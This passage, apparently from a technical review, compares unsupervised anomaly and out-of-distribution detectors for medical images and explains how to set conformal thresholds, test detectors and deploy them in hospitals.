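| AutoDDPM (diffusion) | 0.836 | 0.927 | 0.737 |
| Feature reconstruction, scored by SSIM | 0.911 | 0.932 | 0.772 |
| Original ImageNet features | 0.870 | 0.972 | 0.717 |

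A different method came first on each of the seven datasets. Feature reconstruction led on RSNA, AE-U on the VinDr-CXR chest X-rays (0.769), mean-shifted fine-tuning on Brain Tumor (0.973) and perceptual loss on retinal photographs (0.856). AnatPaste, which learns from artificial lesions, led on skin (0.807), AutoDDPM on tissue patches (0.807) and a denoising autoencoder on BraTS2021 slices (0.859). Some of these leads were tiny, such as 0.001 on Brain Tumor.

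The autoencoder with perceptual loss has the highest average over the seven datasets, 0.820, compared with 0.785 for the original ImageNet features and 0.690 for the plain autoencoder. That makes it a sensible default for a hospital that cannot predict what its anomalies will look like, though it did worse than the plain autoencoder on skin images.

### How much pretrained features help

Most of the strongest methods use a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. These methods include perceptual loss, feature reconstruction and the simplest method, a Gaussian distribution fitted to the network's original features. AE-U is the main exception. In *Unsupervised Pathology Detection*, Lagogiannis, Meissen and colleagues (2023) had already compared thirteen detectors on four medical datasets and found that methods using pretrained features outperformed earlier ones on several types of image.

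Two methods from factory inspection did less well when Cai and colleagues tested them on medical images. DeSTSeg trains a student network to imitate a pretrained one and looks for places where the two disagree, while CFA compares small regions of an image with stored normal ones. On RSNA, DeSTSeg had an AUROC of 0.796 and CFA had 0.651, both below the 0.870 achieved with the Gaussian distribution. Good results on manufacturing defects are therefore a weak reason to choose a detector for a hospital.

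The results on Brain Tumor are probably too high for every method. Cai and colleagues assembled the dataset from public collections, and its healthy and tumour slices come only partly from the same collections. A detector could score higher by detecting differences between the collections, as Heer and colleagues found with scanners. On BraTS2021, where healthy and tumour slices come from the same set of scans, the original ImageNet features reached an AUROC of only 0.728. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so the mixed sources may explain only part of the gap.

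A hospital with no set of normal images could try AnomalyCLIP, which builds on a model trained on image-text pairs and needs no training images from the new dataset. With its published weights, it scored 0.958 on Brain Tumor and 0.849 on BraTS2021, so it may be worth trying on brain scans. It scored only 0.664 on RSNA and was hardly better than guessing on the varied chest findings in VinDr-CXR, at 0.518.

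When Cai and colleagues doubled the image height and width to 128 × 128 pixels and kept the code at 16 numbers, the plain autoencoder's AUROC fell on all seven datasets, by 0.001 to 0.031. Deeper networks brought no consistent gain. A hospital can therefore start with the small model and focus on choosing the error measure, which made a much larger difference.

### Local lesions and global changes

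Results differ between datasets partly because the datasets contain different kinds of anomaly. In the X-ray, brain and retina datasets, an abnormal image is mostly a healthy one with a lesion in some area. In the skin and tissue datasets, the whole image belongs to a different category, which Cai and colleagues call a global semantic anomaly.

Short codes suited the local lesions, but not the skin images. On skin, lengthening the code from 4 to 128 numbers raised the AUROC from 0.678 to 0.758. Cai and colleagues suggest that a longer code helps the network rebuild moles but not the abnormal skin images, because those look so unlike moles.

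On tissue patches, the best method was AutoDDPM, which produces sharper reconstructions, while the plain autoencoder tended to score normal patches as more anomalous than abnormal ones. But AutoDDPM was no better than the plain autoencoder on skin, and it was worse on retinal photographs, at 0.724 against 0.790. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the noise AutoDDPM adds, which hides a lesion well only if the noise and the lesion have similar patterns. Only two of the datasets contain global anomalies, and a different method did best on each, so there is no general rule for choosing a method for such images.

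Artificial lesions are most useful when a hospital knows roughly what abnormalities it needs to find. CutPaste creates them by copying a patch of the image to a random place, then trains a network to detect the change. AnatPaste confines the pasted patches to the lungs, which makes them look more like real disease. On RSNA, CutPaste scored 0.682 and AnatPaste 0.884. But AnatPaste scored below the plain autoencoder on retinal photographs and on BraTS2021. It led on skin images, which is hard to explain because its designers made it for chest X-rays.

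The network's features also give a better anomaly score than its prediction of whether an image contains an artificial lesion. Discarding the final classification layer and fitting a Gaussian distribution to the features raised AnatPaste's AUROC on RSNA from 0.769 to 0.884. The network had learned to recognise artificial lesions, but its features also helped detect real ones.

### Showing where the lesion is

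The ranking is different for a radiologist who wants to see the lesion. For finding tumour pixels on BraTS2021, the denoising autoencoder had an average precision of 0.755, compared with up to 0.622 for AnomalyCLIP, 0.601 for AutoDDPM and 0.504 for feature reconstruction. Methods trained to outline artificial anomalies reached at most 0.149, because real tumours looked too different from the artificial ones.

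The denoising autoencoder uses a U-Net, a network with direct connections that carry fine detail from the encoder to the decoder. These connections preserve detail in healthy tissue but could also copy the lesion into the reconstruction. According to Cai and colleagues, training the network to remove coarse, blotchy noise prevents this.

This evidence comes from one type of MRI scan, FLAIR. Tumours are usually bright on FLAIR scans, and pixel brightness alone beat every detector except the denoising autoencoder. Lagogiannis and colleagues left FLAIR out of their comparison for this reason and used T1 and T2 scans instead.

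### Why published scores are hard to compare

For their 2026 review of unsupervised detectors in brain MRI, Behrendt and colleagues found 203 items and kept 89 after removing those that dealt with other kinds of image or relied on supervised learning. They could not say which models perform best, because the studies used different scan settings, processing steps and anomaly scores.

The type of scan and the processing steps can change a detector's score even when the model stays the same. Detection is easier on FLAIR scans than on T1 scans. Some researchers smooth the error map or delete small isolated spots before scoring it, which removes false alarms but may also remove small lesions. Others mask out everything outside the brain. A new model may have a higher published score than an old one because of one of these choices.

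The review is still useful for ruling out methods. Behrendt and colleagues note that feature-based methods often give coarse maps of the anomaly, that training on artificial anomalies may not carry over to real disease, and that reconstruction methods often need careful processing of the error. Many methods are also slow on full 3D scans. A hospital that needs a precise outline of a small lesion can use these limitations to narrow its choice before testing.

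### Combining models and error measures

The Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge, first held in 2020, gives teams a common test. Its normal data are MRI scans of healthy brains and CT scans of the abdomen, and teams score both whole scans and individual pixels. According to Gutbrod and colleagues, the test data include artificial damage to images as well as unseen medical conditions. Results varied widely between kinds of anomaly, and no method was robust enough for immediate clinical use.

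In *Enhancing Reconstruction-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Brain MRI*, Huijben, Amirrajab and Pluim (2024) used the challenge's 800 brain scans to test how well a simple autoencoder could perform with a better anomaly score. They trained on 720 scans and kept 80 for testing, taking the middle 20 slices of each. To each of the 1,600 test slices they added a disc of uniform brightness with a radius of 20 to 40 pixels.

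The method combines two autoencoders. The smaller one compresses a slice to a 2 × 2 grid with 32 numbers at each position, or 128 numbers in all. It returns roughly an average brain, so it produces false alarms in healthy tissue. The larger one uses an 8 × 8 grid, or 2,048 numbers. It preserves the patient's anatomy but also copies much of the disc, so it risks missing the anomaly.

For each model, they calculated two error maps. One was LPIPS, a perceptual measure based on a pretrained network. The other was the contrast part of SSIM,

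c = (2σ₁σ₂ + C)/(σ₁² + σ₂² + C),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of brightness in matching windows of the slice and its reconstruction, and C is 0.0009. The final map is the average of LPIPS and 1 − c over both models.

A uniform disc has a standard deviation of σ₁ = 0. If a model copies the disc but adds faint texture with σ₂ = 0.03, then 1 − c is 0.5. For healthy tissue with σ₁ = 0.10 and σ₂ = 0.08, 1 − c is only about 0.02. This probably explains why contrast could reveal the disc even in the larger model, where the absolute error was small.

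The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for finding the disc's pixels.

| Score | Small model | Large model | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.26 | 0.15 | – |
| Contrast | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Contrast and LPIPS | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Changing the error measure greatly improved the score, and combining the models improved it further. However, Huijben and colleagues chose the measures and models on these same discs, so 0.66 is probably optimistic. Contrast is also unusually well suited to detecting a perfectly uniform anomaly. The median team in the 2020 challenge scored about 0.77 on a similar test, but the discs were up to twice as large, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

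Without further tuning, the combined detector scored 0.50 on smaller discs, 0.55 on swapped patches and only 0.18 on thin black stripes. It gave slices with simulated whole-image faults, including blur, noise and patient movement, higher scores than clean copies of the same slices, but a clinic would never have those copies for comparison. For noise, movement and two other faults, the simulation also altered the empty background, which made detection easier.

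Here, the anomaly score rose as blur increased. Yamaç and colleagues saw the opposite with squared error. The difference suggests that a score combining contrast and perceptual error could suit a hospital that wants to catch blurred brain scans.

### Protecting an existing classifier

When the task is to reject foreign inputs, the classifier's features and outputs are already available. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 methods that can be added to a finished classifier without retraining it, using three benchmarks that contain 14 datasets.

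What counts as near or far depends on the classifier's task. For the model that names surgical instruments, smoke in the same kind of operation counts as a change of appearance. Other operations with different instruments are near-OOD, while eye surgery and images of bowel polyps are far-OOD. For a model that recognises dividing cells in tumour tissue, other cancers in people and dogs are near-OOD, while cells drawn from the breast with a needle and cervical cells with a different stain are far-OOD.

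Methods that perform best on everyday photographs generally did not perform best on these medical images, so a hospital should not choose one based on a photograph benchmark. Gutbrod and colleagues tuned each method's settings on a separate portion of the foreign images. A hospital without such images would have to use default settings and might get worse results.

*DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) trains a new classifier for every image the hospital wants to check. The classifier learns to separate the new image from the diagnostic model's training images. If it succeeds after a few rounds of training, the new image must have some distinctive feature, so the detector treats it as unfamiliar. An ordinary image takes longer to separate. Training stops when the classifier has recognised the new image five times in a row and classifies at least 85% of the training images correctly.

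The training images can stay with the company that developed the diagnostic model. The hospital trains a copy of the classifier on the new image, the company trains another on its own images, and they exchange and average only the network weights. Random crops and other alterations keep the network from memorising the new image. In the full version, CC-DIsoN, the company uses only training images whose diagnosis matches the one the diagnostic model gave the new image.

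Wagner and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays with pacemakers, skin images with rulers, breast ultrasound images with written annotations, and the tumour tissue benchmark from Gutbrod and colleagues. Two of their baselines, CIDER and PALM, use contrastive training with class labels and score images by Mahalanobis distance. ViM combines the classifier's features with its outputs. The table gives average AUROCs.

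| Method | Marks and devices | Near-OOD tissue | Far-OOD tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 0.597 | 0.552 | 0.811 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.630 | 0.632 | 0.904 |
| ViM | 0.649 | 0.641 | 0.929 |
| CIDER | 0.740 | 0.632 | 0.865 |
| PALM | 0.686 | 0.645 | 0.994 |
| CC-DIsoN | 0.795 | 0.690 | 0.983 |

PALM separated far-OOD tissue almost perfectly but was little better than Mahalanobis distance on near-OOD tissue. CC-DIsoN did best on near-OOD tissue and on marks and devices. However, at a threshold that caught 95% of the marked images, it would also flag an average of 56% of ordinary ones, compared with 72% for CIDER. CC-DIsoN also takes between 40 seconds and 4 minutes per image, so it can't be used where results are needed immediately.

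Baseline results can depend heavily on the set-up, even for a familiar method. Wagner and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.608 for Mahalanobis distance on the same 228 annotated ultrasound images for which Anthony and Kamnitsas had reported 0.771. The difference may come from the choice of layer, the details of the network or the selection of ordinary images. A hospital trying Mahalanobis distance should therefore test several layers before rejecting it.

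### Finding classes that were missing from training

The diffusion detector of Abdi and colleagues works without a classifier or image reconstruction. Its AUROC, averaged over six datasets, was 0.833 on classes left out of training (near-OOD) and 0.937 on images from other datasets (far-OOD). A diffusion model that reconstructs the image averaged 0.758 and 0.774.

The strongest competitor was an energy-based model that also trains on artificial examples of unfamiliar images. Its results cover only four of the six datasets. On those four, it averaged 0.798 for near-OOD and 0.979 for far-OOD, practically equal to the diffusion detector's 0.809 and 0.978. The diffusion detector's advantage is that it can reuse one pretrained model for several kinds of image.

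The choice of pretraining images strongly affected detection. When Abdi and colleagues pretrained the diffusion model on tissue images, it detected unseen classes of blood cell with an AUROC of 0.896, slightly better than a model trained on blood cells themselves. Pretraining on several pooled medical datasets gave 0.775, and pretraining on ImageNet photographs gave only 0.597. Photographs are therefore a poor choice for pretraining this method, although they are a good source of features for comparing medical images. A model trained from scratch on blood cells needed about 10,000 normal images to approach the pretrained one, so the pretrained model is the better starting point for a hospital with fewer images.

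### Whole slides in pathology

A pathology slide can contain billions of pixels and a mixture of tumour and ordinary tissue, so detectors made for small patches do not transfer easily. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a foundation model, a large network pretrained on pathology images and their text descriptions, to place slides and phrases in the same feature space.

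Their detector, ZIO, protects a model that distinguishes two common types of lung cancer. For each type c, it averages the features of several written descriptions to get t_c and takes the features of one example slide, v_c. It adds the two with equal weight and scales the result to length 1, giving a prototype w_c. A new slide with features z has the familiarity score

s = max_c sim(z, w_c).

A low score means that the slide resembles neither type. Neither the foundation model nor the detector needs further training.

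Kahya and colleagues class slides stained by a different method as very far-OOD. They class cancers with a distinct appearance, such as brain tumours, melanoma and uterine cancer, as far-OOD. Gland-forming cancers of the breast, colon and pancreas are near-OOD because they closely resemble one of the lung cancers. The AUROC was above 0.999 for the different stain, and averaged 0.965 over the four far-OOD tests and 0.968 over the eight near-OOD tests. Uterine cancer was harder to detect than any of the near-OOD cancers, despite being classed as far-OOD. A threshold that accepted 95% of the lung cancer slides also accepted 38% of the uterine cancer slides.

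Using both text and an example slide worked better than using either alone. On the near-OOD tests, descriptions alone averaged 0.927 and example slides alone averaged 0.944. Kahya and colleagues compared ZIO with 40 other detectors on the same foundation-model features, and ZIO had the highest average. Mahalanobis distance came fairly close in the tests they list separately, trailing ZIO by 0.019 to 0.055 on five of them, while classifier confidence scored between 0.77 and 0.81.

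The comparison may still be biased towards ZIO, which used the foundation model's features directly. The other detectors used a classifier that Kahya and colleagues had trained to separate the two lung cancers, and this classifier may have discarded information about other tissue. A nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis distance on the foundation model's features would be a fairer comparison, and is easy for a hospital to try.

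Rare lung cancers were the hardest test and the most relevant to missed diagnoses. ZIO's AUROC was 0.870, compared with 0.797 for Mahalanobis distance. On lung slides without cancer it reached 0.976 and 0.973, but those slides came from a different archive than the familiar ones, so differences in preparation may have raised these scores.

### Where to start

Each suggestion in the table rests on only a few datasets, so a hospital should compare it with a simple alternative on its own images. The original ImageNet features are a good alternative for disease detection because they need no training, and Mahalanobis distance is a good one for protecting a classifier.

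| Job | Images | First method to try |
|---|---|---|
| Find unseen disease | Chest X-rays, brain MRI slices, retinal photographs | Autoencoder with perceptual loss |
| Find unseen disease | Skin images | Feature reconstruction, scored by SSIM |
| Find unseen disease | Tissue patches | AutoDDPM |
| Locate bright lesions | Brain MRI | Denoising autoencoder, checked against pixel brightness |
| Catch blur and other whole-image faults | Brain MRI | Two autoencoders, scored by contrast and LPIPS |
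| Reject a different kind of image | Tissue patches, with a finished classifier | ViM |
| Reject a different kind of image | Tissue patches, with a classifier that can be retrained | PALM |
| Catch marks and devices | X-ray, skin and ultrasound images | CC-DIsoN, or CIDER if results cannot wait |
| Flag other cancers | Whole pathology slides | ZIO |

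## Setting a threshold and testing the detector

A detector's scores only rank images, so a hospital must choose the score above which it flags an image. It can do this without any abnormal images. It chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate, such as 5%, scores normal images that were not used to train the model, and sets the threshold at the score that 5% of them exceed.

The images used to set the threshold have to be new to the model, because a network tends to reconstruct its training images better than others. On chest X-rays, Cai and colleagues found lower errors on the training images than on new normal ones, even with very long latent codes. A threshold based on training images would therefore be too low and cause more false alarms than planned. All the images from one patient should also go into the same set, because slices of the same brain resemble one another.

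### What the threshold guarantees

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, turn this procedure into an exact rule. The hospital sets aside n normal images for calibration. For a new image x with anomaly score s(x), the conformal p-value is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration images that score at least s(x)) / (n + 1).

The detector flags x if p(x) is at most α, the tolerable false-alarm rate. With 99 calibration images and α = 0.05, it flags an image if no more than four of them score at least as high as that image, because (1 + 4)/100 = 0.05.

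If the new image is normal and comes from the same source as the calibration images, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking and therefore has a 5% chance of landing in the top five. This is true for any detector, so the rule controls false alarms but doesn't limit misses. A detector that assigned random scores would flag 5% of normal images and catch only 5% of anomalies.

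The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have collected. With 99 images, the actual long-run rate lies between about 1.7% and 10% for 95% of possible calibration sets. With 999 images, the range narrows to about 3.7% to 6.4%. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter rule that keeps the rate at or below the target for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but it can catch fewer anomalies.

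Thresholds calibrated on few scans often miss their target error rate. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026), in *MIRTO*, tested four detectors on MRI scans of brain tumours, using 24 scans for calibration and 312 for testing. They wanted the volume of healthy tissue wrongly marked as abnormal to exceed a chosen limit in at most 10% of new scans. Theory predicts that about 29% of calibration sets this small will miss that target, and about 30% did in 1,000 random splits of the data.

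They also tried a threshold that kept the average volume of false positives on the calibration scans within 20 cm³, but this didn't reliably limit false positives for individual patients. Depending on the detector, between 16% and 30% of the test scans exceeded 20 cm³, and the worst scan for each detector had at least 210 cm³ of false positives. The conformal rule reduced the share of scans above 20 cm³ to between 3% and 10%, but it also lowered the Dice score by 0.05 to 0.12. The Dice score measures, from 0 to 1, how well the marked region overlaps the real tumour.

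### When the scanner or population changes

The guarantee fails when new images come from a different source, because a new normal image is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false alarms. If a new scanner raises every score by 1, the false-alarm rate rises to 26%.

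A drop in scores is harder to notice. If the new scanner produces smoother images and lowers every score by 1, false alarms fall to 0.4%, which may look like an improvement. But a detector that used to catch 90% of some kind of anomaly would now catch only 61%, assuming the scores for those anomalies have the same spread and also fall by 1.

*Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* applied one fixed threshold per method to three groups of healthy people. The share of healthy tissue marked as abnormal differed widely between the groups, and was generally highest on scans from 1.5-tesla machines, which were rare in the training data, and lowest on a group whose scans resembled the training data. The study chose each threshold for the best overlap with lesions, not for a fixed false-alarm rate, but the false-alarm rate would also vary between groups if the threshold were based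 on normal images.

The study suggests adapting the threshold to the scanner, scan settings or patient group, which requires enough normal images from each group. With 20 calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, so the conformal rule can't provide a lower false-alarm rate.

### When anomalies are rare

Even a threshold that works as planned can produce mostly false alarms. If a hospital screens 10,000 scans, of which 100 are unfamiliar, a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 90 unfamiliar scans and 495 familiar ones.

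| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unfamiliar scans | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 ordinary scans | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, or about 15%. Staff would have to check more than six flagged scans, on average, to find one unfamiliar one, and the detector would still miss ten others. This is probably unusable for a hospital that has to investigate every flag.

Yet this detector has an AUROC of 0.98 if the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, because AUROC doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar scans are. Test sets can hide the problem further. Cai and colleagues tested on 1,000 normal and 1,000 abnormal images for each of their chest X-ray datasets. On such a set, this detector would produce 900 correct flags and 50 false alarms, so 95% of its flags would be right.

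If π is the share of unfamiliar scans, S the sensitivity and F the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

πS / (πS + (1 − π)F).

A hospital should calculate this with its own estimate of π. In the example, raising the threshold until F is 1% would reduce the false alarms from 495 to 99. The detector would then catch 73 of the unfamiliar scans instead of 90, and 42% of the scans it flagged would be unfamiliar.

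Hospitals that check scans in batches can directly limit the share of flags that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m scans from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most qk/m, and flags the first k scans. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected share of false flags at or below q, averaged over calibration sets. Flagging 100 of 10,000 scans at q = 0.1 requires all 100 to have p-values of at most 0.001, which requires at least 999 calibration images.

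### Starting with simple baselines

Before testing a model, it helps to measure how well the same images can be ranked without one. On the Brain Tumor MRI dataset, Cai and colleagues treated darker images as more abnormal and got an AUROC of 0.804. AnoDDPM with simplex noise, a far more complicated detector, reached 0.672. However, Cai and colleagues chose darkness for this dataset and brightness for the others, which gave the baseline some help.

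The amount of anatomy in an image is another useful baseline, because brain slices with more tissue also show tumours more often. To check whether a detector merely responds to brain area, Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee compare each tumour slice only with tumour-free slices of similar brain area from the same patient. If the matching works, brain area alone should score 0.5 in this comparison.

A detector can also score well on whole images when its anomaly maps point to the wrong place. While preparing their benchmark, Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee found that they had read one detector's maps with the image axes in the wrong order. The mistake lowered the voxel-level AUROC from 0.936 to 0.616, but the slice-level AUROC was still 0.915. A simple check is to count the patients whose tumour voxels generally score lower than their healthy ones. This was true of 26% of patients when the axes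 were in the wrong order, but only 2 of 312 after the order was corrected.

### Reporting each kind of anomaly separately

Suppose 90% of the test anomalies are wrong body parts, which the detector ranks with an AUROC of 0.99, and 10% are small lesions, which it ranks no better than chance. The overall AUROC is 0.94, and a reader who sees only that figure can't tell that the detector is useless for small lesions.

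Results should also be reported separately by lesion size and contrast. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* divided stroke scans into four groups by the amount of damaged tissue, and every method's Dice score fell as the damage got smaller. Across all methods and diseases, Dice ranged from about 0.03 to 0.65. The choice of threshold mattered most for small lesions, such as those of multiple sclerosis.

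A report should also define what counts as a lesion and what counts as finding one. The tumour masks in the *MIRTO* test set contain 5,473 separate pieces, but only 472 are at least 50 mm³, and none of the detectors found any of the smaller ones. A detector that found 236 of the larger pieces would therefore have a sensitivity of 50% if the small pieces were left out and 4% if they were included. Across thousands of reasonable ways to run the evaluation, the choice of detector explained only 14% of the variation in lesion sensitivity, while the definition of a lesion explained 34% and the overlap required to count it as found explained 27%.

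### Repeating the test

Retraining the same model with a different random seed can change its results considerably. Over three seeds, the AUROC of MemAE on BraTS2021 had a standard deviation of 0.077, compared with 0.003 for the autoencoder with perceptual loss. An average over seeds doesn't show how well the one trained copy a hospital runs will perform. Blind spots can appear or disappear between training runs, so that copy and any retrained replacement each need their own tests.

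The number of test patients also limits how precisely a test can measure a detector's performance. If a detector catches 90 of 100 anomalies, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 82% to 95%. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee estimate this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing patients at random from the test set, with replacement, and recalculating the results. They draw whole patients because treating every slice or voxel as independent would make the results look more certain than they are.

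### Inserting synthetic lesions

Few hospitals have enough images of real lesions of every size and contrast, but they can add artificial lesions to held-out normal images. A basic test would use discs with radii of 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels, each slightly, moderately or much brighter or darker than the surrounding tissue. The tester keeps the threshold fixed and tabulates the share of images flagged for each combination of size and contrast. Scoring the same images without the discs shows how many the detector would have flagged anyway.

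A short calculation can estimate which lesions a reconstruction detector will flag. Suppose a healthy image usually has a total squared error of 5 and the threshold is 8. If the model replaces the lesion with healthy tissue, a lesion of A pixels that differs from that tissue by c adds roughly A·c² to the error, so A·c² must be at least about 3 for the image to reach the threshold.

| Difference from healthy tissue | Smallest lesion flagged |
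|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33 pixels |
| 0.2 | 75 pixels |
| 0.1 | 300 pixels |

If the detector misses lesions well above these sizes, the model is probably copying them into its reconstruction. If it misses only the smaller ones, ordinary reconstruction error is probably hiding them, and a different error measure may help.

Discs test only changes in brightness, so the set should also include altered texture and displaced or enlarged structures. It should not include the kind of artificial lesion used to train the detector. Even a varied set is more useful for finding failures than for predicting success, because real disease can look quite different from any artificial lesion.

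### Searching for blind spots

Synthetic lesions can miss blind spots that lie far from any normal image. Bouman and Heskes advise users of autoencoders to search for these directly. As in their digit experiment, the search looks for codes z whose decoded images G(z) the autoencoder rebuilds with a low error

e(z) = ‖G(z) − G(E(G(z)))‖².

In principle, searching codes instead of pixels misses no image with zero reconstruction error. Such an image is identical to its own reconstruction, so the decoder can produce it from some code.

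Testing 100 values of each number in a code takes 10,000 trials if the code has two numbers and 10³² if it has 16, so Bouman and Heskes suggest projected gradient descent for larger codes. This method changes the code in small steps that reduce the error, and moves it back whenever it leaves the permitted region. The search should start from many codes, including some far from those of the training images, because a search that starts near the training codes may find only normal images.

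Someone then has to look at the low-error images, since some may be unusual but normal, like the slanted 1 that Bouman and Heskes found. A clear anomaly that scores below the threshold proves that the detector has a blind spot. Finding no such anomaly is weaker evidence that it has none, because the search covers only a tiny part of the latent space.

### Inspecting the highest-scoring normal images

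The normal images with the highest scores largely determine the threshold, so labeling mistakes among them matter most. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that anomalies hidden in the calibration set often make the detector flag too few images. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images labeled normal are actually abnormal, and all 20 score in the top 5%. Only 30 of the 50 images in that top 5% are then normal, so the real false-alarm rate is 30/980, or 3.1%. In the bell-curve example, sensitivity would fall from 90% to 85%.

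Hidden anomalies that score lower than normal images instead lower the threshold, which causes extra false alarms. Blurred images might score this low with a reconstruction detector, so some of the lowest-scoring images are worth checking as well.

A radiologist reviewing the 50 highest-scoring images may find missed disease, faulty scans, or healthy people who are rare in the normal set, such as the very old. The hospital should remove the diseased and faulty scans and recalculate the threshold. It should keep the scans of healthy people, because removing them would make the false-alarm rate look lower than it will be in use. If many of these healthy people come from one group, that group needs more training images or its own threshold.

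### Datasets that are too easy

A detector can score well on a test by using cues other than the abnormality. On Hyper-Kvasir, the plain autoencoder of Cai and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.995, well above the 0.907 published for f-AnoGAN. But the corner thumbnails in this dataset differ so consistently between normal and abnormal images that a detector could separate most of the images without using the area that shows the bowel.

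The same autoencoder also did very well on OCT2017, a set of retinal scans, but this dataset is easy for a different reason. Its diseases visibly distort the layers of the retina, so the detector may be responding to real disease. However, good results on such obvious damage are weak evidence of how it would handle early or subtle cases. Hyper-Kvasir has the same problem because its polyps are large and have clear edges.

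A hospital can look for a shortcut by covering the suspicious region, such as a corner, in every image and repeating the test, or by scoring that region alone. If the region alone separates the two groups, the hospital cannot use the dataset to tell whether the detector recognises disease. When the shortcut has no obvious location, it can help to compare normal images from the two sources. If the detector separates them, it is responding to something other than disease.

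### Tuning on the test anomalies

Results are also too optimistic when researchers use the test anomalies to choose the model. Suppose eight versions of a detector all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and chance moves each test score by about 0.02, independently of the others. The highest of the eight scores will be about 0.73 on average.

Cai and colleagues, for example, picked their code lengths using their test results. For a hospital with only normal images, the fair result is the one obtained with a length fixed in advance.

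Choosing the threshold on the test images can have a similar effect. For two of the detectors in *MIRTO*, thresholds matched to the test scans gave Dice scores 0.02 to 0.07 higher than thresholds set on the 24 calibration scans, at false-positive limits of up to 20 cm³. For another detector, the difference was close to zero. The choice of threshold can also change which method appears better. One diffusion detector scored 0.020 higher than another with the calibration thresholds, but the difference disappeared when both produced the same volume of false positives.

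Tuning a detector on a separate set of anomalies may not show how well it will find a disease nobody anticipated. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* tuned its methods on separate patients, but that group included every type of lesion in the final test. Its results are therefore a fair estimate only for new patients with those diseases. To estimate performance on unanticipated diseases, researchers should keep whole kinds of anomaly out of the tuning set and test on them only once, at the end.

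### What a detector can learn from normal images alone

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) ask when a detector trained only on normal examples can reach any desired accuracy, given enough of them. Some errors are unavoidable if the same input could be either normal or abnormal. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection can be impossible even when normal and abnormal inputs never overlap.

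To see why, suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and every anomaly is the same number, which never occurs among normal inputs. Even a million normal examples don't identify which of the remaining numbers is the anomaly. A detector that accepts unseen numbers therefore misses every anomaly, while one that rejects them flags almost every new normal input.

Garov and Chaudhuri also show that, assuming only that normal and abnormal inputs never overlap, no method can guarantee an expected error rate below π(1 − π) in every case that fits the assumption, where π is the share of inputs that are anomalies. With 1% anomalies, this limit is 0.99%, only slightly below the 1% error rate of a detector that never flags anything.

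Detection becomes possible with further assumptions. If every anomaly lies more than a known distance r from all possible normal inputs, a nearest-neighbour detector can use r as its threshold and flag any input farther than that from its closest normal training example. It then never misses an anomaly, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. Detection is also possible if normal inputs and anomalies don't overlap and there is a known limit on how fast the density of either one can change.

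The number of normal images needed may still be enormous. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that some fixed number of examples is enough for every case if the gap is known and the normal inputs occupy a region of limited size, but not if only the gap is known. Even in a limited region, dividing each feature's range into ten parts gives 100 cells for two features and 10¹⁶ for 16. Real images occupy only a small part of this space, which may be one reason detectors work better in practice than in these worst cases.

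A hospital cannot confirm such a gap from its normal images alone, because the gap depends on where the anomalies are. The encoder can also remove it by giving a lesion the same features as healthy tissue.

For the same reason, passing a list of tests cannot show that a detector will catch anomalies that are not on the list. If the detector catches all 100 randomly chosen examples of one disease, the hospital can be 95% confident that its sensitivity to that disease is at least 97%, as long as future cases come from the same source. This result does not guarantee any minimum sensitivity to a different disease. In the two-pixel example, a detector could flag a thousand test images with unequal pixels and still give (100,100) a score of zero.

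## Running the detector in a clinic

A hospital can run a detector before a diagnostic model, run it alongside the model, or use it to set the order in which scans are read. This choice determines what happens to a flagged scan and who bears the consequences of a mistake.

The detector runs before the model, and flagged scans never reach the model. Staff check whether they have the right file and export it again or repeat the scan if necessary. If the scan is valid, a radiologist reads it without the model's help. A false alarm takes staff time and delays that patient's result, and patients who are rare in the normal set will be delayed more often. If the detector misses an unfamiliar scan, the patient gets a diagnosis from a model that wasn't trained to read such images.

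When the detector runs alongside the model, the radiologist still sees the diagnosis for a flagged image, with a warning attached. A false alarm does less harm in this setup because it doesn't hold up the diagnosis, but radiologists who see too many warnings may start to ignore them. If the detector misses an unfamiliar image, the radiologist may trust a bad diagnosis more than they would have without a detector.

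A triage detector moves high-scoring scans to the top of the queue. A radiologist still reads every scan, so a miss delays a diagnosis rather than preventing it, but the delay affects a patient who needed to be seen first. False alarms also make other patients wait longer.

### Filtering out invalid files

Some checks need no learned detector. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs imaging models inside six hospitals. At the Montreal Heart Institute, between 6 June and 22 July 2026, the software handled 607 jobs for three models that read X-ray videos of the heart's arteries. It rejected 92 of them (15%) before any model ran because the patient's study contained no images of the required type. Whenever a model did not run, the worklist shows staff the reason.

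An image's metadata can also reveal unfamiliar scanner settings. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, several detectors failed to recognise a change in slice thickness. The scanner records the thickness in the file, so a one-line rule can detect the change.

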